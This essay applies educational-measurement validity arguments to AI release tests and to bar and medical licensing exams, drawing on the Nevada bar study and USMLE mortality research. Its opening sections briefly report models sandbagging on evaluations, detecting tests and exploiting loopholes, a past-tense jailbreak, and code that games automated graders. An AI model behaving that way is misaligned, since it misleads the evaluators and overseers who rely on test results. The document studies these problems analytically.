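# Validity Arguments for AI Deployment Gates When Outcomes Cannot Be Observed

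## How a validity argument works, and what is missing when outcomes are unseen

A gating evaluation, or gate, is a test that decides whether a person may practise a profession, or whether an AI system may go into use and under what safeguards. Examples include bar and medical licensing examinations, and the tests that AI developers run before a release to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. People who rely on a gate treat its score as a sign of a real-world result, called the criterion outcome, such as harm to patients or a successful attack.

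In educational measurement, the discipline behind school and professional exams, validity means the soundness of how a test score is interpreted and used. A score can be a reasonable indication of what candidates know and still be a poor reason to reject them. Over several decades, the discipline has developed a method for setting out the reasoning from score to action, called a validity argument, and examining each step. Philosophers of machine learning have begun to apply this method to tests of AI systems.

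A university can check an entrance test by admitting students, recording their grades and seeing whether the high scorers did better. The designers of a gate have to justify it before the outcome it guards against has occurred. Once the gate operates, it also removes much of the evidence. A licensing board, for example, never sees how the candidates it rejected would have treated patients. For catastrophic misuse of AI, the evidence is missing altogether, because nobody may give a model to would-be attackers and measure the harm to learn whether the release test was right.

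### The evaluation gap in AI testing

Tests of AI systems do not reliably predict even outcomes that people can observe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research synthesis by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), finds that performance on tests before deployment does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world, and calls this the "evaluation gap".

Many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, don't measure the capability they are named for. A multiple-choice format lets a model reach the right answer by a shortcut, which makes its score too high. Scores can also be too low, because in experiments some models have performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging. Dangerous capabilities are also hard to test realistically, because evaluators may have to prompt the model into dangerous activity, including some of the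 tasks involved in developing weapons.

Good scores may also fail to carry over to real use. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which language models fine-tuned to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or offering unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. In a second study, medical models with strong benchmark results still produced unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions. Both findings concern bad advice, which researchers can count in ordinary use. They are good evidence that a high score can coexist with a bad outcome, but they don't show how often that happens with weapons capability, where the comparable record would consist of attempted attacks.

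Testers also cannot foresee every way a system will fail. For example, researchers have bypassed safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense. According to Bengio and colleagues, the problem has grown since the first edition of the International AI Safety Report in January 2025, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Developers still plan around test results. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage risk as their models grow more capable. These frameworks typically tie extra safeguards to capability thresholds.

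### Criterion, content and construct evidence

Measurement specialists traditionally sort the evidence for a test into three kinds. Criterion evidence relates scores to the criterion outcome. Content evidence concerns whether the tasks cover and represent the activity the decision is about. Construct evidence concerns whether scores reflect the claimed ability, or construct. It comes from how scores relate to other measures, from the processes test-takers use, and from theory.

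A test for surgeons could have all three kinds of evidence. Criterion evidence would be a finding that surgeons with high scores later have fewer patients with complications. Content evidence could come from a panel that compares the test's tasks with a log of the operations surgeons perform. Construct evidence could be a steady rise in scores over the years of training, or recordings that show candidates reasoning from anatomy rather than just recognising the question.

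In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, a report for the American College Testing program, Michael Kane (1990) counted how many of the validity standards in the profession's 1985 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* dealt with each kind of evidence. Of the 25, 16 dealt with criterion evidence, two with content evidence and three with construct evidence. Most of the guidance was therefore about criterion evidence, the one kind a licensing board was likely to lack.

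Kane's own complaint was that the *Standards* explained how to carry out each kind of study but gave little help in deciding which studies a particular test needed. He feared that test developers would collect whatever evidence was easiest to get and treat it as complete. He also saw no way for them to tell how much progress they had made, since the list of possibly relevant studies is endless. He compared their situation to that of a pilot who is flying fast with a strong tail wind but has lost his radio and compass.

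### Two arguments

Kane's remedy was to start from the reasoning and use it to decide which evidence to collect. An interpretation/use argument is the stated chain of inferences and assumptions that leads from test performance to a conclusion and a decision. Kane called it the interpretive argument in 1990; the longer name appears in Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013). The validity argument is the evaluation of that chain, using the evidence for and against each inference and assumption. Brennan (2013), in *Commentary on "Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores"*, reduces validation to two steps, specifying the claims and then evaluating them. The first step is easy to skip. A developer can publish many pages of test results without stating what is supposed to follow from them, and then nobody can tell which results would count against the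 conclusion.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, who apply Kane's scheme to machine-learning benchmarks, write the structure as a formula:

M(F) ∧ A → I

M(F) stands for the measurements on a set of models F, A for additional assumptions, and I for the inference that somebody wants to draw. I does not follow from the measurements alone. One example is the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition in which researchers tried to predict the life outcomes of young people. Every model predicted poorly, and some researchers asked whether such outcomes are unpredictable in principle. Drawing that conclusion from the poor scores requires ruling out other explanations, such as too small a sample or features that nobody recorded. An AI developer who concludes from failed test runs that a model cannot do something dangerous reasons the same way. The failed runs are M(F),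 and A has to include the assumption that the failures were not due to weak prompting, missing tools or too few attempts.

Validation has two stages. In the formative stage, test developers write the argument down, judge its plausibility on the evidence they already have, and revise the test or the claim. In the summative stage, they look for the most doubtful remaining assumptions and run studies that could refute them. Kane thinks errors of logic are fairly easy to find and fix, and that assumptions are the harder problem, especially those nobody has noticed. Evaluators cannot check every assumption, because each new study brings assumptions of its own. At some point they accept the rest as background knowledge, just as a psychologist who measures reaction times trusts the physics of the electronic timer. Validity in this sense is a degree of plausibility, not a proof. Some theorists reject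 this definition because they consider validity a property of the instrument itself.

### The four inferences

*A contemporary approach to validity arguments* (2015), a practical guide for medical educators to Kane's framework, identifies four inferences in getting from a single observation to a final decision: scoring, generalization, extrapolation, and the decision itself.

The scoring inference is the step from an observation to a score. It assumes that the scoring rule rewards the right things and that graders apply it consistently. Agreement between independent graders supports it, and so does a review of the answer key or, with an AI system, the transcripts. It typically fails when the rule gives credit for the wrong thing. For example, if an automatic grader accepts any program that passes a handful of checks, a model can get full marks by writing code that passes those checks without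 doing the task.

Generalization is the step from the score on these tasks to expected performance on all tasks of the same kind. People take it without noticing. They say that John got 60 on the placement test, in Kane's example, and not that he got 60 on the test he took on May 6 in auditorium B, with Professor Jones marking. The shorter sentence assumes that another day, room or marker would have served equally well, and the same goes for another set of similar questions. How far that holds is a question with a numerical answer, and a branch of statistics called generalizability theory supplies it. For a test in which everybody attempts the same tasks, the formula is:

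coefficient = person variance / (person variance + task-related error variance / number of tasks)

Person variance is the spread of stable differences between test-takers. Task-related error variance is the spread that arises when the same person does better on one task than on another of the same kind, for reasons specific to the task or the moment. The coefficient runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of the variation in average scores that comes from stable differences between people. If, for illustration, the person variance is 0.25 and the error variance is 0.75, a single task gives a coefficient of 0.25. Ten tasks give 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.075), about 0.77, and forty give 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.01875), about 0.93. The first nine extra tasks therefore add 0.52, and the next thirty add only 0.16. These figures apply to a test that ranks people. A gate compares each score with a fixed cutoff, so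 an unusually hard or easy selection of tasks also counts as error, and the corresponding coefficient is the same or lower.

Benchmarks rely on a directly comparable inference. Freiesleben and Zezulka distinguish a model's empirical error, its average error on the test items, from its expected error, its average error over the whole distribution from which the items came. We can infer expected error from empirical error if the test data are independent of the model, the items are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. Weaker versions of each condition can suffice, though they sometimes require a larger sample. A common cause of failure is a leak of test questions into the training data, after which a high score may reflect memory of those questions.

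Evaluators can do nearly all of this with test data alone. Feldt and Brennan, whom Kane cites, gave that as one reason researchers give so much more attention to reliability, the consistency of scores, than to validity. For the same reason, a gate can have excellent figures for generalization while nobody knows whether it works.

The extrapolation inference goes from performance on test tasks to performance in the world. For example, a student answers separate multiple-choice questions in one sitting, and the college concludes that she can use algebra wherever she meets it. This inference assumes that people understand the relation between the two kinds of behaviour fairly well, for instance because both draw on the same mental processes. Criterion evidence supports it most directly. Without such evidence, one can compare the tasks with the real activity or study how test-takers arrive at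 their answers. Extrapolation fails when real situations require something that the test left out, as when a model answers written questions about a laboratory procedure but cannot help someone whose experiment has gone wrong. Kane admits that the line between extrapolation and generalization is blurred, because test developers rarely draw a random sample from the universe they care about.

Adding more tasks of the same kind does not improve extrapolation. If a person's average over an unlimited number of test tasks correlates 0.5 with performance at work, the expected correlation between actual scores and work performance is 0.5 multiplied by the square root of the coefficient. That gives 0.44 with ten tasks and 0.48 with forty. A thousand tasks would bring it very near 0.5, but no number would raise it above 0.5, because that limit depends on how the test tasks differ from the work. Only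 different tasks can change the limit. Freiesleben and Zezulka make a similar point about ImageNet, a benchmark in which models sort images into predefined classes. Researchers treat success on it as progress in image classification at large, but the three statistical conditions alone do not justify that conclusion.

AI systems raise a further difficulty that licensing boards seldom face, since candidates for a licence want to pass and do their best. If a model underperforms on a test of dangerous capability, its score understates what it could do elsewhere, and extrapolating from that score makes the system look safer than it is. More careful grading would not help, because the answers do not show the model's full capability.

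The decision inference is the step from expected real-world performance to an action. It needs a threshold and a judgment of how much harm wrong decisions do, and it assumes that the action will have its intended effect without side effects that outweigh the benefit. Relevant evidence includes results for people on either side of the threshold and estimates of the harm from a wrongful pass compared with a wrongful failure. Even when the three earlier inferences are sound, a decision can be wrong because the threshold is in the wrong place or the action does no good. Brennan ties decision rules closely to consequences for this reason, and *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* ranks the implications and their associated decisions as the most important inferences.

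Kane writes that an interpretation/use argument is "no stronger than its weakest links", and concludes that evaluators should start with the most doubtful assumption, because more evidence for an assumption everybody already accepts adds little. A developer who expands a quiz from ten questions to forty and reports a reliability coefficient of 0.93 has improved the test, but the argument is about as weak as before if the open question was whether quiz answers are evidence of ability in laboratory work.

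### An algebra placement test, link by link

Kane's example is a college that offers a regular course in calculus and a remedial course in algebra. New students take an algebra test. Those who score at or above a cutoff go into calculus, and the rest go into the remedial course. Kane sketches three assumptions behind this arrangement. First, algebra is a prerequisite for calculus, meaning that students without it are likely to have great difficulty. Second, the test measures the algebra that the calculus course requires, with reasonable reliability and no substantial systematic error. Third, students who reach the cutoff know enough algebra to succeed in calculus, while students below it lack some or all of what they need.

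Scoring and generalization let the college infer skill at algebra problems of that type from a set of marked answers. If the questions are so wordy that they test reading, this inference fails and every later conclusion loses its support. Extrapolation, the inference from skill at those problems to readiness for calculus, can fail on its own. For example, the calculus instructor may teach the necessary algebra along the way, so that low scorers manage well even though the scores are a sound measure of algebra. Kane stresses that later conclusions depend on earlier ones but not the reverse. An evaluator who finds a fault can therefore often drop one use of a test and keep the rest.

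The decision rests on the easily overlooked assumption that the remedial course teaches the missing algebra and that students who pass it then have a better chance in calculus. It also assumes that students above the cutoff would gain little from the course. If the course is useless, placement wastes a term for every student sent there, however accurately the test measures algebra. The decision also depends on the value judgments that preventing failures in calculus is worth the cost of a second course and a testing programme, and that sorting students is better than redesigning the calculus course to accommodate all of them.

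Course results can settle some of these assumptions and not others.

| Assumption | Could course results check it? |
|---|---|
| Calculus requires algebra | Yes, though the study would add little, since most calculus problems are hard even to state without algebraic notation |
| The test measures the relevant algebra | Only indirectly; a comparison of the questions with the techniques the course uses is better evidence |
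| The cutoff is right | In part; results show the chance of success at each score, but how to weigh the two kinds of error is a judgment |
| The remedial course helps low scorers | Yes, if some low scorers go straight into calculus for comparison |
| High scorers would gain little from the remedial course | Yes, if some high scorers take it |
| Preventing failures is worth the expense | No |
| Placement beats a redesigned course | No, unless the college builds the redesigned course and tries it |

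The conditions in the table matter because the placement rule removes one side of the comparison. Once the college enforces the cutoff, nobody below it enters calculus without the remedial course, so the records don't show how low scorers would have done without that course. To find out, the college can look up results from before it introduced the rule. It can also let a few low scorers, some of whom will fail, go straight into calculus and compare them with similar students who took the remedial course first.

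### The chain without the outcome

Nobody may run that experiment when the result would be an epidemic. Evaluators can still check the first half of the chain by comparing graders, searching for leaked questions and computing a coefficient, because none of that requires observing an outcome.

Extrapolation loses its most direct check and has to rely on content and construct evidence. The college could gather such evidence before any grades came in, by listing the algebraic techniques that the calculus course uses and matching the test questions to the list. Specialists can likewise break an attack into steps and check which ones the test covers. Often they cannot test the dangerous steps themselves, so they use a proxy task, which is safe or cheaper, in their place. The likeness between the proxy and the real task is then another assumption that needs support. Kane's remarks on content analysis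 suggest that such work can make an interpretation more or less plausible, and can sometimes rule one out, but cannot by itself establish what processes lie behind an answer. Specialists can therefore reject a test that omits a crucial step of the attack, but they cannot conclude that a test is adequate just because it includes every step.

The decision inference is also weaker, because nobody can use outcomes to adjust the threshold. A college that sees too many students fail calculus can raise its cutoff the following year. The developer of a dangerous-capability test gets no such feedback, or gets it once and too late, and must set the threshold by judging how bad each kind of error would be. In 2025, several AI developers could not rule out from their tests that new models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons, and they released the models with additional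 safeguards. They acted on how bad a wrong answer would be while the extrapolation inference was still unsettled. Bengio and colleagues call the policymaker's version of this problem an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Later events may not resolve the uncertainty either, because if no attack comes, the safeguards may have prevented one or the models may never have been able to help.

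## Licensing lawyers and doctors

Licensing boards have defended decisions without outcome data for much longer than AI developers have. Each US state decides who may practise law or medicine, and for most professions it requires a degree, a pass in one or more examinations, and evidence of good character. The main test for lawyers is the bar examination. In most states it combines the Multistate Bar Examination (MBE), which has 200 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as contracts and evidence, with essays and often performance tasks, in which candidates do a simulated piece of legal work.

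Kane argued for this test as research director of the National Conference of Bar Examiners, which produces the MBE. In *The Role of Licensure Tests* (The Bar Examiner, 2005), he defines competence as the ability to use professional knowledge, skill and judgment to solve the kinds of problems that arise in practice. A state could judge that ability by watching candidates practise, predicting how well they will practise, or testing particular competencies that practice requires. Kane defends testing competencies, partly on its merits and partly because he thinks the other two methods do not work.

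### Observed practice

If a board could watch every candidate handle a large, representative sample of real cases and grade the work accurately, it would need only the scoring and generalization inferences, with no extrapolation. Kane thinks both inferences fail in a profession as varied as law.

Scoring fails because nobody can write marking rules in advance for a real dispute with several parties. Graders have to rely on general criteria and their own judgment, and they can see the candidate's age, race and appearance while grading. Generalization fails because task-related error is large in professional work. A student may research one legal issue very well and miss the point of a related one. Kane cites a 1971 account of the National Board of Medical Examiners, which spent three years trying to develop a reliable bedside examination for medical students. When two examiners rated the same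 student in different situations, their ratings agreed no more than would be expected by chance.

More observations per candidate would reduce this error, but a single piece of legal work can take weeks. Boards are also unwilling to let untested candidates handle the cases where a mistake would do the most harm. They can simulate those cases or supervise the candidate closely, but either choice makes the sample less like real practice. An apprenticeship supplies more observations, but usually in one workplace and under one supervisor, who finds it harder to be impartial the longer they work with the candidate. Kane accepts observed practice for narrow licences, such as a technician's licence to operate one kind of equipment.

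### Prediction

Employers often use a test score to predict how well somebody will do a job. They can check the prediction when the job has a countable product, but law doesn't have one. Although income, awards and publications are easy to record, they don't measure the quality of service clients receive. A criterion that covers both tax advisers and criminal defenders has to be very general, so in practice it becomes a rating by somebody who knows the lawyer, which has all the problems of observed practice.

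Licensing also makes it harder to check whether test scores predict performance in practice, because people who fail never practise. Kane regards the difference between them and the people who pass as the main issue in evaluating a licensing test. He adds that no prediction will be very accurate, because health, opportunities and life events also affect a career, and that nobody can say how accurate a prediction needs to be.

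Susan Case, the conference's director of testing, pointed out in The Bar Examiner in 2009 that even with a good measure of how well lawyers practice, a bad result would be ambiguous. If too many new lawyers turned out to be poor ones, the exam questions might be flawed, or they might be fine and the passing score too low. In a validity argument, the same data could count against either the extrapolation inference or the decision inference.

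### Building a test of critical competencies

Kane prefers to base the validity of a licensing exam on three inferences: from answers to a score, from the score to the candidate's level in a set of critical competencies, and from that level to readiness for practice. He calls a competency critical if a serious lack of it would make it difficult to practise effectively. Support for these inferences comes mostly from the process of building the test.

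Developers of licensing exams begin with a practice analysis, a study of what newly licensed practitioners do. For law, this is typically a survey of new lawyers about their work, and the developers use the answers to decide which areas of practice to test and how much weight to give each. The National Conference of Bar Examiners still treated a practice analysis as the necessary starting point when it described its methods in The Bar Examiner in 2023. Experts then remove areas too advanced or specialised for a beginner, and practitioners and law teachers identify the knowledge and skills that the remaining work requires. They pay special attention to problems that are uncommon but harmful if missed, because the licence exists to protect the public.

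A trial may last for months, so an exam question covers only one decision from it. For example, the candidate reads a question the prosecutor has asked a witness and takes about a minute to choose the defence lawyer's best response from four options. Question writers leave out routine work, which reveals little about competence, and tasks too complicated to score consistently. For essays, they write a model answer in advance, and graders practise on sample papers until their marks agree.

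Case described the checks that followed. Subject specialists outside the staff wrote all the questions. Twice a year, an outside professor and a practitioner judged whether each MBE question posed an appropriate task in a believable situation. Newly licensed lawyers took the essay and performance questions under examination conditions before candidates did. The conference also compared scores with law school grades and found reasonable correlations. Apart from those correlations, nearly all of this is content evidence, which American courts have had to judge in disputes over teacher tests.

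Kane admits that the method limits the test to critical competencies that can be measured fairly and consistently in the available format. Written exams measure legal analysis well, but measure negotiation, reliability and client handling badly or not at all. This type of content evidence is therefore better at showing that the tested competencies matter than at showing that no important ones are missing. Kane answers that law schools and character reviews cover some of what the exam misses.

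A more basic objection is that the legal profession has never settled which competencies lawyers need. According to *Building a Better Bar*, a study that set out to define minimum competence in law, bar examinations had been given for more than a century without an agreed definition based on evidence, and without one nobody can know whether the examination measures minimum competence or is an artificial barrier. This doesn't refute Kane's scheme, but every inference in the scheme depends on the list of competencies, and an expert panel can agree on a list out of shared habit.

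### Necessary but not sufficient

The argument rests mainly on the claim that the competencies are necessary for effective practice but not sufficient. A lawyer who knows contract law may still be a poor negotiator, but one who doesn't know it puts clients at risk. A low score therefore supports a much stronger conclusion about practice than a high score does. A candidate who scores low probably lacks the competencies and is unlikely to practise adequately without them, so the board can treat the candidate as not ready. A high score shows only that the candidate probably has the competencies, because good practice also takes honesty, conscientiousness and skill with people. In release tests for dangerous AI capabilities, by contrast, a low score clears the system.

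This asymmetry suits a licence because the state uses the score only to turn people away, and a pass means only that the lawyer meets a basic standard. It also reduces the evidence needed. In The Bar Examiner (2009), Kane advises test developers not to add claims they do not need, because modest claims require less evidence. On this view, the National Conference does not have to show that a lawyer who scored 160 serves clients better than one who scored 145.

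The argument still contains a prediction. Kane writes that low scorers "will have substantial difficulties performing adequately in practice", but the board keeps these people out of practice, and Case concedes that there is no way to find out whether the prediction is true. The examiners have thus given up a broad claim about everybody who takes the test, which researchers could partly check, for a narrower and more believable one that researchers cannot check. The narrower claim is believable because of reasoning about the work. It is hard to see how somebody who cannot recognise a contract problem could protect a client from one. That reasoning is strong for a candidate who gets almost everything wrong but weak for one who misses the passing score by two points.

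It also does not establish where the passing score should be. Kane leaves that to panels of experts who know entry-level practice, and warns against setting the standard above what such practice requires, since more mastery does not necessarily mean better work. States have set different passing scores on the MBE. Nevada Lawyer's *Bar Exam News* (2023) lists 133 in New York, 138 in Nevada and 139 in California, which had required 144 until 2020.

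Kane's advice on combining scores also shows how loosely he uses "necessary". If every competency on the test were strictly necessary, candidates should have to pass each part separately. He recommends adding the parts together instead, so that a strong result on one can make up for a weak result on another. His reason is that the weighted sum is more reliable, with a reliability in the low 0.90s, compared with about 0.9 for the MBE and 0.7 for the written part. Requiring a pass on both would be hardly more consistent than using the written part alone, and would fail some candidates because of one harsh grader. Kane therefore treats a certain overall level of legal skill as necessary, rather than each competency on the list.

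### Range restriction

Researchers who try to check a licensing test against later performance also face a statistical problem called range restriction. They can compare scores with performance only for people who passed. Without the low scorers, the scores vary less, which lowers the correlation between scores and performance.

If scores follow a bell curve and relate to performance in a straight line, a standard formula gives the size of the effect:

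observed correlation = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Here r is the correlation among all candidates, and u is the standard deviation of scores among those who passed divided by the standard deviation among all candidates. If r is 0.50, scores follow a bell curve and the top 60 per cent pass, then u is about 0.65 and the observed correlation is 0.325 / 0.925, or about 0.35.

An imprecise measure of performance lowers the correlation further. If the performance ratings of the people who practise have a reliability of 0.50, the correlation is multiplied by the square root of 0.50, which reduces it from 0.35 to about 0.25. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common. That share was 25 per cent among all candidates, but even a researcher who made no mistakes would find about 6 per cent among those who practise.

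| Candidates who pass | Correlation seen with a perfect outcome measure | Correlation seen with an outcome measure of reliability 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Top 80% | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Top 60% | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Top 20% | 0.26 | 0.18 |

The examination is equally good in every row. A board that makes its gate stricter will therefore see the correlation fall, even though the test has not become worse.

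Defenders of an examination can misuse this arithmetic. A small correlation among licensed practitioners is compatible with either a strong or a weak relation among all candidates. Estimating the correlation among all candidates from the observed one requires assuming that the same linear relation holds below the passing score, where nobody has outcome data.

### Two studies of lawyers

One way around the problem is to measure candidates before any of them has passed or failed. In *Relationship of Bar Examinations to Performance Tests of Lawyering Skills*, Klein (1983) compared 485 applicants' results on a typical bar examination with their results on a two-day performance test of basic oral and written legal tasks. Klein found that the two tests measured similar but not identical skills. The subjects were applicants, so they did not have to pass the bar examination to be included in the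 study.

Klein's result gives some support to the extrapolation inference, because the scores overlapped even though choosing the best of four answers and drafting a document are different activities. But the performance test also had set tasks, a time limit and no client, so part of the overlap may come from being good at examinations. Some research on medical licensing has the same weakness. *The impact of large scale licensing examinations in highly developed countries*, a systematic review, found several studies that compared licensing scores only with the same people's results in medical school examinations.

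The Nevada study was the first published comparison of bar examination scores with lawyers' actual work. It grew out of a 2017 newspaper article in which David Faigman, dean of a law school in San Francisco, criticised California's high passing score. Richard Trachok, chair of the Nevada Board of Bar Examiners, wrote to disagree. According to UC Law SF (2025), Faigman's school, Faigman asked Trachok whether California's lawyers were better than New York's just because California's passing score was higher. Neither had data, so they designed the study together and got the Nevada Supreme Court's approval.

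The researchers invited the 1,414 Nevada lawyers with one to five years' experience, and 37 per cent took part. Supervisors, fellow lawyers and judges rated each participant's work, and the participants rated themselves. The ratings covered five abilities, drawn from an earlier Berkeley project that had identified 26 factors in effective lawyering: analytical reasoning, understanding of legal concepts, identifying the relevant facts and issues, organising work, and writing. The researchers matched the ratings for 524 lawyers to their examination scores.

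Faigman and Trachok reported in Nevada Lawyer that MBE scores had a "negligible, although positive" relationship with the ratings. The essay and performance questions did no better overall, though both correlated modestly with the judges' ratings. In the journal version, *Putting the Bar to the Test*, Scott, Goggin and colleagues (2024) also found little relationship for either the MBE or the essays, and concluded that the usefulness of these tests is in question. UC Law SF adds that nearly half of those who failed at their first attempt performed at least as well in practice as those who passed. If exam results were unrelated to performance, about half would do as well as the typical first-time passer, so this figure is consistent with a very weak relation.

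Range restriction alone does not explain the result. In a sample of 524, a correlation of 0.25 has a margin of error of about 0.09, so one of that size would probably have been detected. Either the true correlation is well below 0.50 or the ratings were less reliable than the worked example assumes. There are reasons to doubt the ratings. Taking part was voluntary, and each lawyer named the two supervisors and two peers who would do the rating (Nevada Lawyer, 2021). People tend to choose colleagues who think well of them, so ratings cluster at the top of the scale. The medical examiners' bedside trial also suggests that raters who see a person in different situations may hardly agree, and no examination can correlate strongly with ratings that are mostly noise. The only notable correlation was between lawyers' results on the written papers and judges' ratings, perhaps because judges read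 much of what lawyers write.

The first-time failures do not supply the missing data on people below the passing standard either. Everyone in the sample held a licence, so those who had failed once had later passed, in many cases after months of further study. They therefore met the examination's standard of competence by the time they began to practise.

Nevada acted on the study anyway. In May 2025 its Supreme Court adopted a new system, starting in February 2027, that replaces the MBE with a shorter test of basic law that students can take during their degree, a Nevada performance test, and 60 hours of supervised practice. Trachok, who began as a defender of the examination, said he would not have given up the MBE without the study. But no outcome evidence supports the new system, and it brings back the observation of candidates at work that Kane rejected. Sixty hours of low-risk work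 with one or two supervisors is a small sample by his standards. The supervised practice may be good training, but it is probably a less reliable measure of competence than the test it partly replaces.

### Examination scores and patients' deaths

Doctors in the United States take the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which has three parts called Steps. Hospitals record which patients die, an outcome that does not depend on anyone's opinion.

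Norcini and colleagues first linked licensing exam scores to patient outcomes in *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care* (2014). They studied 60,958 hospitalizations for heart attack or heart failure in Pennsylvania between 2003 and 2009. The 2,525 attending physicians had all graduated from medical schools abroad and taken the Step 2 test of clinical knowledge. After adjustment for severity of illness and for doctor and hospital characteristics, each extra point on the test was associated with 0.2 per cent lower mortality, and a standard deviation, about 20 points, with about 4 per cent lower mortality.

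A larger study by Norcini and other colleagues, some from the National Board of Medical Examiners, covered 196,881 Pennsylvania hospitalizations from 2017 to 2019 for heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, stroke and chronic lung disease. It was not limited to graduates of foreign schools, and it used each doctor's average score on the three Steps. An average score one standard deviation higher was associated with 5.51 per cent lower odds of death in hospital.

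In *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same data with a model that separates variation between hospitals, doctors and patients, because patients of one doctor, and doctors of one hospital, are not independent cases. About 12 per cent of the variation in the likelihood of death lay between hospitals and 5 per cent between doctors, and most of the rest lay between patients. Higher scores were still associated with lower mortality, with an odds ratio of 0.94 for each standard deviation (95 per cent confidence interval 0.89 to 0.99). Since 2.7 per cent of patients in the sample died, this is about 1.6 fewer deaths per thousand patients. Adding the score to the model left the estimated variation between doctors unchanged to two decimal places, at 0.19, so scores explain very little of why some doctors' patients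 die more often than others'.

Abulela and colleagues point out that doctors who never passed all three Steps are missing from the data, so the true association is probably stronger than the one they found. This range restriction argument rests on the usual assumption that the relation below the passing score resembles the relation above it.

The Sheriff of Sodium, a medical education blog, attacked the larger Norcini study at length in *Journal Club*. It first objects that the National Board produces the examination, that candidates' fees paid for the research, and that nobody outside can repeat the study because only the Board holds the scores. Honest researchers can still make choices that favour the answer they hope for. When 29 teams analysed the same dataset to find out whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, their odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93.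 The blog also objects that the study excluded patients who moved between hospitals and, without good reason, doctors who called themselves hospitalists (specialists in the care of hospital patients). The effect was also small, with a difference of less than two hours in length of stay.

The reanalysis resolves only some of this. The association still holds under a different and more suitable model, but the reanalysis used the same records, and its authors work for or with the same National Board.

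The Sheriff of Sodium's main objection is that medicine is teamwork. A patient with a stroke may see an emergency doctor, a neurologist, a radiologist and several nurses, but the study credits the result to one attending physician. *Decoupling the United States Medical Licensing Examinations (USMLEs) From the Medical Curriculum* calls such attribution an oversimplification for the same reason. The objection is correct about the data, but it doesn't account for the association between scores and deaths. If the wrong doctor gets credit more or less at random, the association should look weaker than it is. Misattribution is a serious problem only if doctors with high scores also have better colleagues.

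Hospitals use USMLE scores to choose among applicants for residency, the years of supervised training after medical school, so a slightly higher score can lead to a better training post, then a better job and better colleagues. The blog calls this the Matthew effect and suggests that grades in organic chemistry might predict deaths just as well. If that is right, scores would correlate with mortality even if the knowledge tested saved no lives, because hospitals' use of the scores would have produced the correlation. Adjusting for hospitals reduces this problem, but it cannot remove the advantage of good training that a doctor carries from one hospital to the next. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* notes that the 2014 study never discusses causation directly, although the study is worded as if better scores were the cause.

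The strongest evidence comes from a different examination, which the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) uses to certify specialists who already hold a licence. ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024) describes a study that ABIM researchers and academic colleagues published in the medical journal JAMA that year. The study followed 6,898 newly trained hospitalists through 455,120 hospitalizations of patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers older people. Patients whose doctor had scored in the top quarter on the examination were 8 per cent less likely to die within seven days of admission, and 9 per cent less likely to return to hospital within seven days of discharge, than patients whose doctor had scored in the bottom quarter.

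Supervisors who had worked with the same doctors for years rated them at the end of residency on a national scale called Milestones, which covers areas including medical knowledge, patient care and professionalism. The ratings had no detectable association with patient deaths or readmissions, although scores on the written examination were associated with deaths. Even the rating for medical knowledge, which is meant to measure the same competency as the examination, showed no association. This is good support for Kane's doubts about observed practice.

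The study also addresses the complaint about hospitalists, since it includes only them. It is less affected by range restriction on its own examination, because doctors can practise without board certification, so the bottom quarter can include people who failed. However, it has the same conflict of interest, because ABIM runs the examination. The effect is also modest. If scores follow a bell curve, the average doctors in the top and bottom quarters are about 2.5 standard deviations apart, so the reduction in deaths is roughly 3 per cent per standard deviation, around half the figure in the USMLE data.

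Supervisors' ratings have some value. *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* compared ratings of doctors' professionalism and communication with patient surveys from their first year of independent work, and found significant associations with every question about the doctor's behaviour and communication. Examinations and supervisors' ratings seem to measure different parts of being a good doctor, as the phrase "not sufficient" would suggest.

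### Whether a licence test has to predict

Bar examiners have a general reply to studies of this kind, which is that the bar examination isn't meant to predict success. Case made this argument in a 2009 column, after talking to someone who worried that no research had tested how well the examination does so. A law school admission test is meant to predict grades, while the bar examination tests whether candidates can apply their knowledge to a set of facts on the day they sit it. Lawyers who fail their clients may know the law well but be disorganised, dishonest or addicted to alcohol, which no written exam will detect.

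The bar examiners took this position more than a decade before the Nevada results, so they did not invent it in response to them. Medical examiners do not share it. Norcini and colleagues wrote that an association between scores and later quality of care is central to the use of their test in licensing. USMLE's *New Study* (2023) presents the Pennsylvania findings as evidence that the examination assesses competencies essential to patient care. If a positive correlation is evidence for a licensing test, a correlation near zero must be at least weak evidence against one.

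How much the Nevada result matters depends on the claim being tested. Faigman and Trachok say they tested the belief that a higher score means a more qualified lawyer. Kane never claimed this. He expected the competencies to matter up to a point and said that more of them might not improve practice, so a flat relation between scores and performance among people who passed is roughly consistent with his argument. The result casts more doubt on the passing score. If lawyers who barely passed do as well as those who passed easily, more knowledge seems to stop making a difference at or below the cutoff, and some of the people just under it would probably have done as well too.

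Setting the cutoff too high also harms some groups more than others. UC Law SF cites American Bar Association figures for 2021, in which the pass rate for white law graduates was 24 percentage points higher than for Black graduates, 15 higher than for Native American graduates and 13 higher than for Hispanic graduates. These gaps do not prove that the questions are unfair, but they increase the harm done by an unnecessary point on the passing score.

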